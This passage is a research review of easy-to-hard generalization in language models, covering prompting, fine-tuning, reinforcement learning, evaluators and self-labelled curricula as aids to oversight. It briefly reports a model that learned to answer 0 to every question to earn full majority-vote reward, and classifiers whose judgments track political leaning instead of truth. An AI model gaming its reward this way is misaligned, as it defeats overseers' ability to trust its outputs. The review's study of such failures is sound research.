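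In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, without changing the model's parameters. Easy school science questions came from grades 3 to 5 and hard ones from grade 8, while a broader science test used high school questions as easy and college questions as hard. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones at least six. Across six human measures of difficulty, easy examples recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap.

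Training on 160 examples instead gave similar results, whether by adjusting the model itself or by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activity. The main exception was GSM8K, where adjusting the model on easy problems worked less well for hard ones.

Easy data could be a better use of a labeling budget. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, the same budget buys twice as many easy examples, and training on them more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy data also gave better results on the college questions when a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong.

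Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and they don't claim that it learns new skills. The result is therefore limited as evidence about problems beyond anything in the pretraining data. They also couldn't rule out that the pretraining data contained some of the test questions. Transfer weakened as the training examples became easier relative to the test questions. For college questions, grade 8 examples recovered 74 percent of the performance gap and grade 3 examples recovered 57 percent.

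### Larger gaps and different kinds of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They used their difficulty scores for language models to divide each benchmark into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned seven models (1 billion to 14 billion parameters) on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The models improved most on difficulty groups next to the one they had trained on. The gain shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

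Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, which correlate only weakly with difficulty for language models, so a model can do well on their hard tests without solving many problems that are hard for models. Human difficulty matters more for oversight, though, because it determines which answers people can label. Kordi and colleagues' result is better evidence of whether training on easy problems generalizes to problems that are hard for models.

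They also did not test a model on new questions from the group it had trained on, which the gap measure requires. A small gain on the hardest group could therefore mean that training on hard questions would also have gained little. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning on any group produced almost no gain on the others. Each ARC group had only about 117 questions, and the models had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so there may have been little left to gain.

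Chess puzzles provide a cleaner negative result, because each has a rating based on how well people do on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports fine-tuning models to find the first move, using 50,000 puzzles drawn from an easy set, a hard set or the full range. The upper limit for the easy set varied between 800 and 1300. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on puzzles well above their training range, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Average accuracy over all the puzzles still rose, so the failure was visible only when hard puzzles were scored separately.

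### Easy rewards and easy-trained evaluators

Reinforcement learning on easy problems seems to transfer better to harder ones than imitation of worked solutions does. Mordig and colleagues trained models only on problems easier than any in their harder test, so random order and the curriculum were both forms of easy-only training. One type of problem combined up to 10 quantities in training and 11 to 19 in the harder test. On those with at least 16 quantities, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 10 percent to 87 percent with random order and 85 percent with the curriculum. Fine-tuning on written solutions sometimes made models worse on the harder problems.

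*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports the same contrast. Training on 802 easier problems improved models' performance on harder ones with every method except plain imitation, and GRPO worked best. When the test presented the same procedures in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative, so what the models learned from easy problems still depended on how those problems were presented.

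Other reinforcement-learning results are less encouraging. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained only on the easiest of five levels scored 97.5 percent on that level and 32.5 percent on the hardest. Any model would score lower on harder problems, so the stronger evidence is that models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that on graph problems, neither easy nor mixed training helped beyond the easy part of the test. But the answer could not be extracted from about 60 to 70 percent of responses, and the study links the failures to limits on response length, so the models may have had the skill to solve the problems but not enough space to finish their answers.

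A trainer can also use labels for easy problems to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, and then apply it to hard problems. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so an evaluator's skill might carry over to hard problems better than a solver's. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, with labels for levels 1 to 3 only. They sampled many solutions to each problem and chose an answer by a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5.

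Using the evaluator as a reward in training helped mainly with easy problems. With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.8 to 34.0 percent, compared with 33.0 for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning on all five levels. The scores by level imply that the 500-problem test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. The model solved 23 more easy problems but only 3 more hard ones (42 instead of 39). A model trained with another algorithm also solved 42 hard problems without training on any hard questions, but only 28 when its training included them, scored by the evaluator. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on problems from all five levels, so labels for hard problems influenced the result.

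### Self-labelled curricula

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, gave a model correct answers to short problems and let it label longer ones itself. The method relies on a model often being able to solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on. For addition, it works as follows:

1. Train a small transformer on 2 million sums with correct answers, using numbers of up to 16 digits.
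2. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, and record the model's answers as labels.
3. If the task needs it, filter out answers that are probably wrong.
4. Train on the original sums and all the self-labelled ones, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch. Then go back to step 2.

The table shows how far the models got. No correct answers entered training after the first step.

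| Task | Longest problem with correct labels | Filter | Longest problem solved reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | none | over 120 characters |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | length | about 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | length and vote | 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | vote | 30 moves |

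Wrong answers to unfamiliar problems tend to be too short, often because the model skips a step, so the length filter discards answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. For the vote on multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starts and kept a label only if at least four agreed. The models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one correctly 31 percent of the time on average, but 93.3 percent of the labels that passed the vote were correct.

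Without a filter, the harder tasks failed. After seven rounds, the multiplication model got only 13.7 percent of six-by-six problems right, and addition in the usual order collapsed within ten rounds. Small errors matter because they compound over rounds. If each round keeps 99 percent of labels correct and errors are independent, about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰) remain correct after ten rounds, and only 43 percent after the 84 rounds needed to go from 16 to 100 digits. To finish those 84 rounds with 99 percent of labels correct, each round would have to keep about 99.99 percent correct.

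Real errors are not independent, and the dependence can increase or reduce later errors. Bad labels make the next model less accurate, which makes the next labels worse, a process Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. But a model can also learn the general rule and treat scattered mistakes as exceptions. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels, accuracy held until there were too many, then fell sharply. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit near the end, did more damage than random numbers. Models trained for 20 rounds tolerated more errors than models trained for five.

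These tasks all have exact rules and an obvious scale of difficulty, unlike a research question in biology. The vote also works only if models make different mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It learned to answer 0 to every question, even when its written reasoning contained the correct answer, and earned the full reward.

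Easier problems delay this kind of collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained by majority vote collapsed sooner on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one. Training on only the easiest third of the harder set prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained with correct answers on the whole set. Easy problems can be selected without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers mostly agree.

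### Failures that no test would reveal

The researchers in all of these studies could measure failure because they had the answers to the hard problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked what might go wrong when nobody has those answers. For their easy-only method, they fitted a simple classifier to a language model's internal activity, using true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the classifier to judge harder statements, alongside methods that need no labels.

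None of the methods was reliable. Most lost over 10 points of accuracy on word problems when the prompt included a statement that someone agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. On politicians' statements, the predictions of the classifier trained only on easy problems matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness.

The easy-only classifier did better at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67 percent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without labelled malicious examples, a trainer could not have told whether they had the useful detector or the poor one. This test is harsher than most because comparing numbers has little in common with reading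 computer commands.

### An experiment to separate the regimes

A single experiment could measure the value of easy supervision, hard supervision and training order. It would train copies of one model in four ways, with equal numbers of examples and updates, and test them on the same new hard problems. The scores below are invented.

| Training | Problems used | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
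| None | none | 20 |
| Easy only | easy | 30 |
| Hard only | hard | 40 |
| Mixed | half easy, half hard, in random order | 46 |
| Easy to hard | the same problems as the mixed run, easy first | 46 |

Here the curriculum gains 26 points over the untrained model, while easy-only training gains 10 and recovers half of the gap. The mixed run does as well as the curriculum, so the order contributes nothing. The first and last rows alone would not be enough to distinguish these effects.

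Experimenters must choose the easy-only run's settings and stopping point without using labels for hard problems, because the run is meant to represent training without them. A fifth run could add hard problems labelled with the model's own filtered answers, to measure how much of the remaining gap self-labelling closes.

Several published studies include three of the four runs. The chess experiment had easy-only, hard-only and mixed runs but no ordered one, and the number of puzzles was equal in nearly every case. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* has the same three runs for reinforcement learning, though its separate hard test had only 15 problems. In *AdaCuRL* (2025), a progressive curriculum beat training on either 10,000 easy problems or 10,000 hard ones. Easy-only training earned high rewards while the model's reasoning grew shorter, and hard-only training earned little reward throughout.

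Parashar and colleagues trained models on hard problems alone, on a mix of difficulties, and on problems ordered by difficulty. They then tested every model on problems harder than any used in training. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Hard only | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 13.3 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
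| One level at a time, easy first | 0.0 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian schedule (best of three) | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

On MATH, the untrained model beat three of the four trained ones, so much of the curriculum's apparent advantage over mixed training came from avoiding a drop in performance. An easy-only run would show whether the hard problems caused that drop. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that, on logic problems, easy-first training helped more with hard problems and hard-first training with easy ones, while uniform mixing did best overall.

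The result of an easy-only run will also depend on which easy problems it uses. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that, on a graph-search task, some kinds of easier problem helped more than others, and it was hard to predict which would help. Training on a mix of all the available difficulty levels, including the hard one, let the model solve the hard task without a schedule. An easy-only run could fail just because its problems were too easy, so the experiment should repeat that run with several different gaps in difficulty between the training problems and the test.
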